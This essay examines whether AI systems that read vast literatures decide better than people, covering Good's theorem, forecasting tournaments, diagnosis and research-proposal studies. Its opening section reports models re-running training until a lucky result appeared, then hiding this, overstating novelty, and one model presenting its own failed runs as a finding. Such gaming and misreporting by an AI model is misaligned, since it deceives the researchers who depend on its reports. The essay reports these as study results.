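Machine learning is a useful field for testing whether reading leads to research, because a model can run the experiments itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a model. Owen and Bye then compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier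 methods.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one came out well by luck. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention it at all. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were.

Owen and Bye then tried the task with models that had been exposed to the answer. The paper was probably in GPT-6 Astra's training data, and the model partly rebuilt the paper's technique without crediting it. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the paper's full text. None of the models matched the original result. This is only one technique from one paper, but it fits poorly with a forecast that treats access to information as the hard part.

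Epoch AI, where Owen and Bye work, has also tested models on its own everyday research. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including short research reports and plans for experiments. Each model had about as much context as a new employee would, and one attempt at each task without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

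In a second round, published on November 17, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

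Epoch's staff wrote the criteria and graded the results, so the scores partly reflect one employer's taste. The best score rose considerably between October and November, if the rounds are comparable, so the weakness may not last. For now, it matters a great deal for Russell's idea, because a machine that has read every cancer paper has also read thousands of results from faulty setups and has to tell them apart from the few that matter.

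### Counting the failures

A list of discoveries can't show how often a system is right. If one proposal in a hundred is correct, a system that makes a thousand will produce ten correct ones, enough for an impressive paper. *Kosmos* describes seven discoveries but doesn't report how many other runs produced no discovery. Researchers in the field likewise cite Swanson's successes and have forgotten his failures, if he had any.

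Such cases can still prove that something is possible, as the fish oil case did by showing that the literature can contain an unnoticed treatment. But they aren't enough for a hospital to decide whether to act on the next suggestion, or for a funder to judge whether the system beats a good biologist with a search engine. Those decisions require a study with a sample that nobody picked for its results, like the 93 random papers or the whole Cochrane issue, and people who attempt the same task.

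Testing Russell's suggestion about cancer in this way would be difficult. Researchers could give a system only the papers from before, say, 2015 and see whether it proposes treatments that later succeeded, but a current model could remember those treatments from its training. They could instead train a model on nothing after 2015, but this is expensive and would probably produce a weaker model. Another option is to test new proposals. Researchers could record a system's best 50 ideas today along with 50 from oncologists, test all 100 in the laboratory without revealing their sources, and count how many from each group worked. The laboratory results might take a year or two. Trials in patients would take much longer, and by then the model would be long out of date.

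## The argument from more reading to better decisions

Someone with a list of 50 proposed cancer treatments still has to choose which ones to test. Russell expects machines with more information and longer foresight to make such choices better than people do. A theorem comes close to proving him right about the benefit of more information.

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability estimate based on more evidence. He imagined someone betting on a horse who could estimate its chances from the choice of jockey alone or from the jockey and much else. On the theory of probability Ayer was criticizing, each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so there is no obvious reason to prefer the second. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with the theorem that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the sum of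 the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Someone who decides without looking at the evidence has to pick the one action that is best on average across everything the evidence might show, while someone who looks first can pick the best action for what it does show. The second person can always choose what the first would have chosen, so looking can't lower the average outcome. It raises the average if the evidence might show something that would make a different action better.

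### A patient who may be ill

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have an illness. Treating a patient is worth +10 if the patient is ill and −4 if not, because of side effects. Not treating is worth 0. With no further evidence, treating everyone averages 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 per patient, so the doctor should treat nobody.

Now suppose the doctor can read a laboratory report that is positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the well. A positive report raises the probability of illness to about 53%, and a negative one lowers it to 3%. Treatment is worthwhile above about 29%, so the doctor should treat only patients with a positive report. Averaged over all patients, this gives:

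0.2 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 4 = 1.16

Knowing for certain who was ill would give 2, so this one report provides more than half of what any amount of evidence could.

But suppose the laboratory has mixed up the samples, and the report is positive half the time whether or not the patient is ill. A doctor who still trusts the report treats a random half of the patients and averages −0.6, which is worse than reading nothing. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the theorem uses the reader's own probabilities, and this doctor still expects to average 1.16.

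More reading helps a reader who knows roughly how far to trust what they read. The doctor needs only a rough idea of the report's reliability. If the report still caught 90% of the ill, its false-positive rate could rise from 20% to 56% before the doctor would do better to ignore it. A doctor who suspected a mix-up should still treat on a positive report unless the chance of a mix-up was above about 66%.

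Russell's forecast compares a machine that has read everything with people who have read less, so the argument also depends on when more evidence is better than less. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if, for every decision, a person can do at least as well with the first as with the second. This holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment's result by adding random noise to the first's. A whole library is more informative than any part of it in this sense, because a reader can ignore the rest. But many collections of evidence can't be ranked this way. For example, a machine that has read every medical journal doesn't necessarily have better evidence about a patient than a nurse who stayed with him all night.

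### Trusting a text too much

Good assumed that the reader updates by Bayes' rule, as the doctor does in going from 20% to 53%. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that this assumption is hard to relax. Within a broad class of updating rules, only Bayes' rule guarantees that extra information never hurts and that it helps with at least some decisions.

Overreacting to a report can do more harm than underreacting to it. Suppose a weaker report raises the probability of illness from 20% to only 25%, which isn't enough to justify treatment. A doctor who overreacts and reads it as 35% will treat the patient, at an average loss of 0.5, while one who underreacts won't. According to Whitmeyer, underreacting readers can fail to benefit from information, and can even do worse with a better report than with a cruder one, but on average they never do worse than if they had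 read nothing.

Overreaction is especially dangerous when someone wants to exploit it. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) considers a hostile party who knows how an agent misreads evidence and offers it choices designed to make it lose. By raising the stakes, this party can make an agent that overreacts lose any amount on average, but it can't make an agent that underreacts lose anything. This suggests that a machine reading the whole library should err on the side of underreacting. PaperQA2 seems to have overreacted when it reported many contradictions between biology papers that experts didn't see.

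Even a reader who updates perfectly can go wrong by misunderstanding where a claim came from. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment might help if the model learned from patients who had received very little treatment, but if those patients had received the heaviest treatment, it may be kinder to offer only palliative care. In the paper's simulations, a single wrong belief of this kind could make a perfectly rational doctor do worse with the prediction than without it, even though the model was sound. The simulations used only one patient characteristic and a linear relationship, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

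Medical papers can be misread in the same way, because a result often depends on which patients took part. A machine that had read everything would at least have read the methods sections, which describe those patients.

### Learning which sources to trust

A machine might learn how reliable its sources are by reading them. If a newspaper's predictions keep failing, later issues will show it, and researchers can check how well the machine has learned by scoring the machine's own forecasts against what happens. The machine also doesn't have to accept anything it reads as certain. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to readers who only become more or less confident of what they have read. However, Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the result doesn't extend to readers with imprecise beliefs, such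 as that a source is right somewhere between 40% and 80% of the time. Readers may have no reasonable basis for a more precise belief about an obscure pamphlet.

More text doesn't always settle which sources are reliable, either. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) consider a university president deciding on a promotion. The head of department tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles there by the candidate would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt that claim. They prove that with some kinds of uncertainty about how evidence relates to the truth, even when the uncertainty is slight, two people can see the same endless stream of evidence and still disagree. Two machines could therefore read the whole library, reason without mistakes, and come to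 different conclusions.

Counting how many sources agree is risky because writers copy one another. Suppose unnecessary treatment were worth −15 instead of −4, so that treatment made sense only when the probability of disease was above 60%. One positive report would raise the probability to only 53%, but two independent positive reports would raise it to 84%. If the second report only repeated the first, a doctor who counted them as independent would treat everyone with a positive result and average −0.6, just as with the mixed-up samples. *Learning about Informativeness* (2024) examines a similar problem for an observer who tries to judge a source from the actions of people who have influenced one another.

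Lies are harder to deal with than errors because liars adapt. On page 181 of his book, Russell says that machines should treat what people tell them as moves in a game rather than statements of fact. This is sensible, but Good's theorem assumes that the reader's choices don't affect the facts that determine how well those choices turn out. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that when this assumption fails, as it can in games, information can lower expected utility. For example, if machines chose drugs for hospitals by reading the literature, drug companies would have a reason to write papers aimed at the machines. People face the same problem with advertising, and a machine could compare far more sources than they can. But a trick that worked on one copy of the machine would probably work on all of them.

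### Limited time to think

Good's theorem also assumes that reading takes no time or other resources. If waiting for the laboratory report did 1.5 units of harm, the doctor should decide without it, because the report is worth only 1.16 units.

The argument also assumes that a reader sees at once everything that follows from a text. Real readers don't, which is why they can learn a great deal from a mathematical proof even though the axioms already imply its conclusion. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. On this measure, computation can create new information, and the order in which the data arrive matters. A machine might therefore gain more by thinking longer about a hundred papers than by skimming another million. Machines could still have an advantage, because they can have far more computing power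 than a person, but the amount they have read would be a poorer guide to how well they will decide.

Someone also has to choose which calculations the machine does. According to Russell, AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go, examines the lines of play that it estimates will improve its eventual move. This applies the value of information to the program's own calculations. The method works because AlphaGo's calculations are all of the same kind. Russell wrote on page 91 that nobody knew how to organize the more varied calculations that real decisions require.

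Extra text can also make language models perform worse. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not harm a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that a few sentences contradicting the evidence made it lose most of its accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that length itself can hurt. Two small models lost at least 7% of their performance, and in one case 48%, when the researchers added about 30,000 tokens of blank space. The larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost less, so this may be mostly a weakness of small models. An ideal reader would ignore blank space, though contradictory sentences might rightly make it less certain.

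One remedy is to read less at a time. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) applies the value of information to retrieval. In principle, a machine could then fetch a passage only if it expected the passage to improve its next decision enough to justify the resources needed to read it. But it would have to estimate that improvement before reading the passage, which is hardest for evidence nobody thought to look for, such as the foundry's ledger.

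### What people never wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that people know more than they can tell. Someone who rides a bicycle well usually can't explain how, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before she can say why. Libraries contain little of this tacit knowledge. A machine can acquire some of it by practice, as Go programs did, but not by reading.

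The economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with knowledge that people could write down but mostly don't. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. Each fact matters to a few decisions for a short time and would usually be out of date by the time it reached a library. People also have reasons to keep some facts private, such as the lowest price they would accept.

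Russell himself answers that machines will do more than read. On page 94, he imagines a machine that also watches through satellites and surveillance cameras and listens to the world's phone conversations. It would capture much of what Hayek had in mind, but the surveillance would be a serious drawback. Ten pages later, Russell describes the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which gathered an estimated 20 billion pages of records and more information than any human organization could process. He presents a machine's ability to process that much information as a danger.

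The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that text carries far less data than sight. By one of his estimates, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 20 million bytes a second arriving through the optic nerves. That is over 1,100 trillion bytes, compared with roughly 60 trillion in Russell's 150 million books. The rate is uncertain, but even at a tenth of it, the child would have received about twice as much data as the books contain.

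But bytes are a poor measure of what a reader can use. Most of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, whereas people write books to pass on what they think is worth knowing. People blind from birth make good decisions, although they also learn by touch and hearing. LeCun's argument seems strong for a robot that loads a dishwasher and weak for a machine that advises on tax. It also matters less for models that learn from images and video.

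### Limits that Russell accepts

Russell warns on page 96 that superintelligent machines would not be omniscient. They couldn't measure the exact state of the world, and they couldn't simulate it faster than it unfolds, partly because the simulation would have to include the machine itself. He thinks they could still predict a good deal by using the right abstractions. For example, he could say almost a year ahead which room he would be teaching in, but not where he would be standing to the nearest millimeter.

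Some knowledge also takes time to get. To find out whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal, a scientist can inject the animal and wait several weeks, or run a simulation. An accurate simulation requires facts about biology that nobody has yet, and getting them would take other experiments. Russell replies that a machine could run vast numbers of experiments in parallel and combine the results into one model. This would speed up research a great deal, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years.

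Machines also have no human experience of their own to help them understand people. Russell says he can find out what it feels like to hit your thumb with a hammer by hitting his own. Machines have to work from people's behavior and the research on it, so he expected them to take longer to understand people well than to gain most other abilities. He may have been too pessimistic, because people write a great deal about how things feel. But they often describe their feelings badly, and a machine can't check those descriptions against its own experience.

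### Better by whose aims

The doctor's decision depends on values as well as facts. A patient who dreaded the side effects might rate unnecessary treatment at −15, which would make treatment the wrong decision after the same positive report. The doctor couldn't learn a particular patient's values from the medical literature, but could ask the patient.

Russell thinks writing can help with this too. In the TED talk, he called it a "massive amount of data" on what people want. On page 181 of the book, he says that even the dullest Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper traded for barley reveal something about people's preferences. Written records also include propaganda, fiction and what he calls the ravings of lunatics, so a machine shouldn't take them at face value. Actions can mislead too. Lee Sedol made a move that lost the game, but he didn't want to lose. To infer what people want from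 what they do, a machine needs a good model of how they make mistakes.

The bias toward the powerful that Russell conceded in books is a more serious problem for learning what people want than for learning facts. The density of copper is the same whoever writes it down, but a merchant's records show what the merchant wanted, not what the barley growers wanted. Russell also suggests looking at how people have arranged the world. They put vases in the middle of the table, for example, because they don't want them to fall and break. This evidence covers people who never wrote anything, but it can mislead, since a family may have a bare floor only because they couldn't afford a carpet.

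Even a machine that knew exactly what everyone wanted would have to choose between conflicting preferences. In the talk, Russell imagines an assistant whose user has forgotten an anniversary dinner at 7 p.m. and is due to meet the secretary-general at 7:30. The assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. It has understood its user perfectly but wronged everyone else on the plane. Russell thinks that weighing many people's preferences is probably the hardest part of the problem, and he hoped for help from economists, sociologists and moral philosophers, who have long debated it.

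## Comparisons of machine and human judgement

People who want different things from a decision often disagree about whether it was a good one. Forecasting contests avoid this problem because entrants give only probabilities, which can be checked against what happened. They also rule out contamination because, as Epoch AI points out, a model can't have trained on the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. Forecasting is therefore the cleanest test of whether machines judge better than people, although a forecast is only one part of a decision.

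### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On the day before the US elections of November 2026, superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning Iowa's Senate seat, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Prices on the betting site Polymarket implied 43%. Turek won, so the scores for that race were:

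Superforecasters: (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23

Polymarket: (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32

A single race is very weak evidence of skill, since an event correctly given a 43% chance will still happen 43% of the time. Comparisons therefore need many questions.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that language models from 2023 were often overconfident and did about as well as random guessing.

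### How the leading systems forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the two types of question in ForecastBench, the best-known test of machine forecasting. A program generates the "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices or counts of armed conflicts. The "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Market questions depend more on judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions favor anyone who can quickly look up how often something has happened before.

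The leading system in July came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent articles and filters out those that are old or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Scott Alexander tried a similar system from the company FutureSearch for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). After some philanthropists started a project against the common cold, he asked the system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Another company's system, Preseen, said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, though their agreement doesn't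 show that any of them is right.

### Parity, with an old human baseline

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5 was the best model they had tested, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026, the scores of systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

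The Forecasting Research Institute reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between Cassi's overall score and the superforecasters'. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because noise could hide a small real difference.

The comparison is also indirect. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and today's systems have answered later questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that on the 57 market questions from the human round with known outcomes, superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, for an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's adjusted score on the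 questions it answered was −0.022, so the first machine lead on market questions is 0.005.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better than individuals, and that they barely updated their forecasts. It also objects to the questions. Sports and climate databases can settle two of the institute's own examples of market questions: whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute says its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts get older.

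A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, because a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The objection applies less to a system like Cassi's, which is itself a small crowd of models.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On November 19, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July comparison as evidence that machines had caught up.

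### Machines against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. It runs tournaments in which AI systems, called bots, and ten professionals with excellent records answer the same questions at about the same time. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, so Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone doesn't apply. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

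Metaculus combines the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, chosen by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the bot team's score against the professionals is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

If the bots said 40% and the professionals 50%, the bots score −22. Averaged over each tournament, the scores were:

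| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18% lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, so the tournament gives no real evidence that the professionals were better. In July, Good Judgment had said that professionals led "by a large margin" on Metaculus, which was true of the earlier tournaments but not of either one in 2026.

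Individual bots did worse than the team. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four professionals did. Combining bots helps because they make somewhat different mistakes, but only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

In the spring Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to anyone, people came first and second and Preseen's system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer contest, including first. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

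The evidence from 2026 suggests that machines and people are roughly equal at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months. Russell expected machines to be better, but on some questions there may be little room to improve on people. Alexander quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect that trained people are already close to the limit of how well events such as elections can be forecast, because the rest is chance. If they are right, machines could read far more than people without forecasting much better. Tournaments over the next few years should show whether scores keep improving once machines are ahead.

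### Beating the market price

ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each market question. This gives forecasters a good starting answer, because the price already summarizes what many people think. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, which suggests that it was mostly repeating them.

Dominus tested whether forecasters had added anything to the market price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market. A few of that many will look good by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, none did demonstrably better than the market. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) came closest. Other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the analysis, so they were not simply the luckiest of 527, and it seems more likely than not that both had some real edge.

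The score subtracts the market's error on the day forecasts were due, which made the test harder than the one Dominus describes, a comparison with the price forecasters were shown. That price was ten days older, and a system without search couldn't have known the newer one. Most systems would have scored better by copying the price in the question. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 69 beat that price, though Dominus doesn't test how many of them were lucky.

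*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that larger models added no more information than smaller ones, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round they took part in.

A Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions had a similar result, according to Good Judgment. The AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s and the AI's at one point fell below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. However, Good Judgment chose this example, and any forecaster who gives an event a 100% probability looks good when it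 happens.

Repeating a market price can be useful, since someone deciding whether to fix a mortgage rate needs an accurate number, whatever its source. But most decisions have no relevant market, and a machine that depends on market prices can't do better than the traders who set them. The Metaculus results therefore matter more for Russell's forecast than ForecastBench's market questions, although bots on Metaculus can also find other people's predictions by searching.

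### Reading, reasoning and calibration

Researchers can test how much of a system's skill comes from what it reads by withholding that information. ForecastBench does this with its own simple models, which answer the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus converts the results to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their skill came from the price. Their own reasoning made their forecasts slightly worse, since copying the price would have scored 70.9.

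Better systems also depend heavily on recent information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system with a Brier score of about 0.10 on 64 live market questions. Without search, its score was 3.6 times as high, or about 0.36, much worse than always answering 50%. A forecaster has to be confident and wrong to score that badly, as a model would be if it mistook last year's situation for today's.

Metaculus found a much smaller effect. It ran eleven bots that used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched in different ways or, in one case, not at all. The bot that did no research did worse than one that used a news service, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Metaculus supplies a paragraph of background with each question, and two-thirds of its yes-or-no questions resolved no, so a bot could do fairly well by assuming that little would change.

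More reasoning helps even when the reading stays the same. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. The pairs aren't fully independent, because they answered the same questions, but the effect is fairly large. GPT-5.1's average score, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with more reasoning.

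The remaining part is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Developers can improve it without any further reading or reasoning by adjusting the final probability. One common method, Platt scaling, looks at a system's past forecasts and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. This helps an underconfident system, while an *a* below 1 helps an overconfident one by moving its forecasts toward 50%. When Metaculus applied the method to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. That is nearly as large as the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench, though the questions were different.

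De Neufville also thinks reading is the machines' main advantage. People use intuition where a proper analysis would take too long, but a machine can read enough to do the analysis. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He also reports that the systems still misapply probability at times, give too much weight to their own reasoning and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

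This is only partly the kind of reading Russell had in mind. These systems gain most from a few recent pages about the question. The pretraining that lets them make sense of those pages covers a much larger part of the world's writing. Researchers can't measure its contribution by removing it, because they would have no working system left to test.

### From forecasts to decisions

Choosing an action requires knowing what would happen if one took it, which traditional forecasting questions don't cover. Alexander distinguishes a traditional question, such as whether the Democrats will win an election, from a conditional one, such as how likely a stock market crash is if they win. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts told him that the systems had probably improved since then but were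 still behind the best superforecasters.

Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. A party might win because the economy is already bad, and the economy might then stay bad. A forecast that the economy is more likely to be weak if that party wins would be accurate, but voting for the other party wouldn't improve the economy. Nobody can rerun a real election to check, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

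### Nixon at the end of 1973

An ordinary language model can't fairly take Russell's Watergate test, which allows only documents from before the end of 1973, because its training text includes many thousands of statements that Richard Nixon resigned in August 1974. Telling the model to ignore this doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to treat an outcome in their training data as unknown and models whose training data didn't include it. Restricting search to old documents has a similar weakness, since the model has been trained on later text that shows which of them turned out to matter.

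A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1974. Some researchers have trained models with earlier or later cut-offs. At the University of Zurich, Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues built the Ranke-4B models, which have cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (Songrun He and colleagues, 2025) describes a series with yearly cut-offs starting in 1999. Neither set includes a cut-off within 25 years of 1973.

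Getting the text is part of the problem. In the United States, works published before 1931 are out of copyright, and Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford chose that cut-off for talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters released in 2026. Much of what people published between 1931 and 1973 is still protected. Dates are also unreliable. Talkie produced some details of the Second World War, presumably because a few later pages had slipped into its training text. Even one sentence about President Ford in the training text would invalidate the Watergate test.

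The Ranke-4B models were trained on 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of Russell's library. Larger models with far more training still forecast no better than chance in 2023, so a model like these would probably fail the test for lack of general ability, regardless of what it had read about Watergate.

The question is also difficult because the evidence that ended Nixon's presidency was not public at the end of 1973, and a bigger model wouldn't change that. The evidence was a White House recording in which he approved a plan to obstruct the investigation, and the public learned what was on it only in August 1974. A careful reader at the end of 1973 would have known that the recordings existed, that Nixon was fighting to withhold them and that one had an unexplained gap of more than 18 minutes. Those facts were good reason to suspect something damaging, and a good forecaster might have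 given Nixon's removal or resignation a fairly high probability.

A single question also can't show who has better judgment. If a machine gave an event a 60% chance, a historian gave it 50%, and the event happened, the machine would get the better score, but that would tell us almost nothing. Researchers would have to ask hundreds of questions from the same moment, such as whether the Arab oil embargo would be over by spring. The live tournaments already do this with current events, so they are a better test than the one Russell proposed.

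### Diagnosing patients

Medical diagnosis is closer to an actual decision, and other doctors can usually establish the right answer later. Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test in which the doctor or machine starts with a short description and must ask questions and order tests. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors diagnosed 20%.

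The doctors weren't allowed to look anything up, though, and the journal picks cases because they are rare or puzzling. A general practitioner would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The test mostly compares recall, where a machine that has read most of the medical literature should do best, so it doesn't show that machines are four times as good at ordinary diagnosis.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison, using 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors made diagnoses from the same text in the patients' records, and other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them. At the first assessment, when there was little information, o1 was right or very close for 67% of patients and the doctors for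 55% and 50%. By the time the patients were admitted to the hospital, o1 had reached 82% and the doctors 79% and 70%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The model's lead was largest when there was least to read, which suggests that it came from what the model had already learned about which illnesses fit which symptoms, rather than from its reading speed. All three worked from text alone. A doctor in the room would also have seen how the patient looked, so doctors probably do better at work than they did in the study.

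A model's diagnosis also helps only if people can get it and use it. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios. Language models working alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Those consulting the models often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

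Clinicians seem to get more out of such systems. In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI studied 39,849 patient visits. In some of them, a model checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with this help made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterward. It compared clinicians with and without the model, so it can't show whether the model would have done better alone, but it involved real patients and decisions.

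### Choosing between research proposals

Machines do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

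This is surprising because models beat neuroscientists on BrainBench, which tests the ability to tell real results from altered ones. One explanation is that published papers contain many results to learn from, but reviewers' reasons for rejecting a proposal mostly stay private. A machine could read every paper in a field and find almost none of the ideas that experts considered and dropped. Forecasting systems also get a score soon after each event, which their developers can use to improve them, while it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was worthwhile.

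TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than project success. Experts are often wrong about which projects will succeed, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. Testing this would require funding both proposals in each pair and waiting for the results.

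## Surveys, bets and the record of predictions

Russell gave no date by which machines would read with understanding, so nobody can check his timing. Others have made dated predictions about machine reading and judgment, and a few have bet on them.

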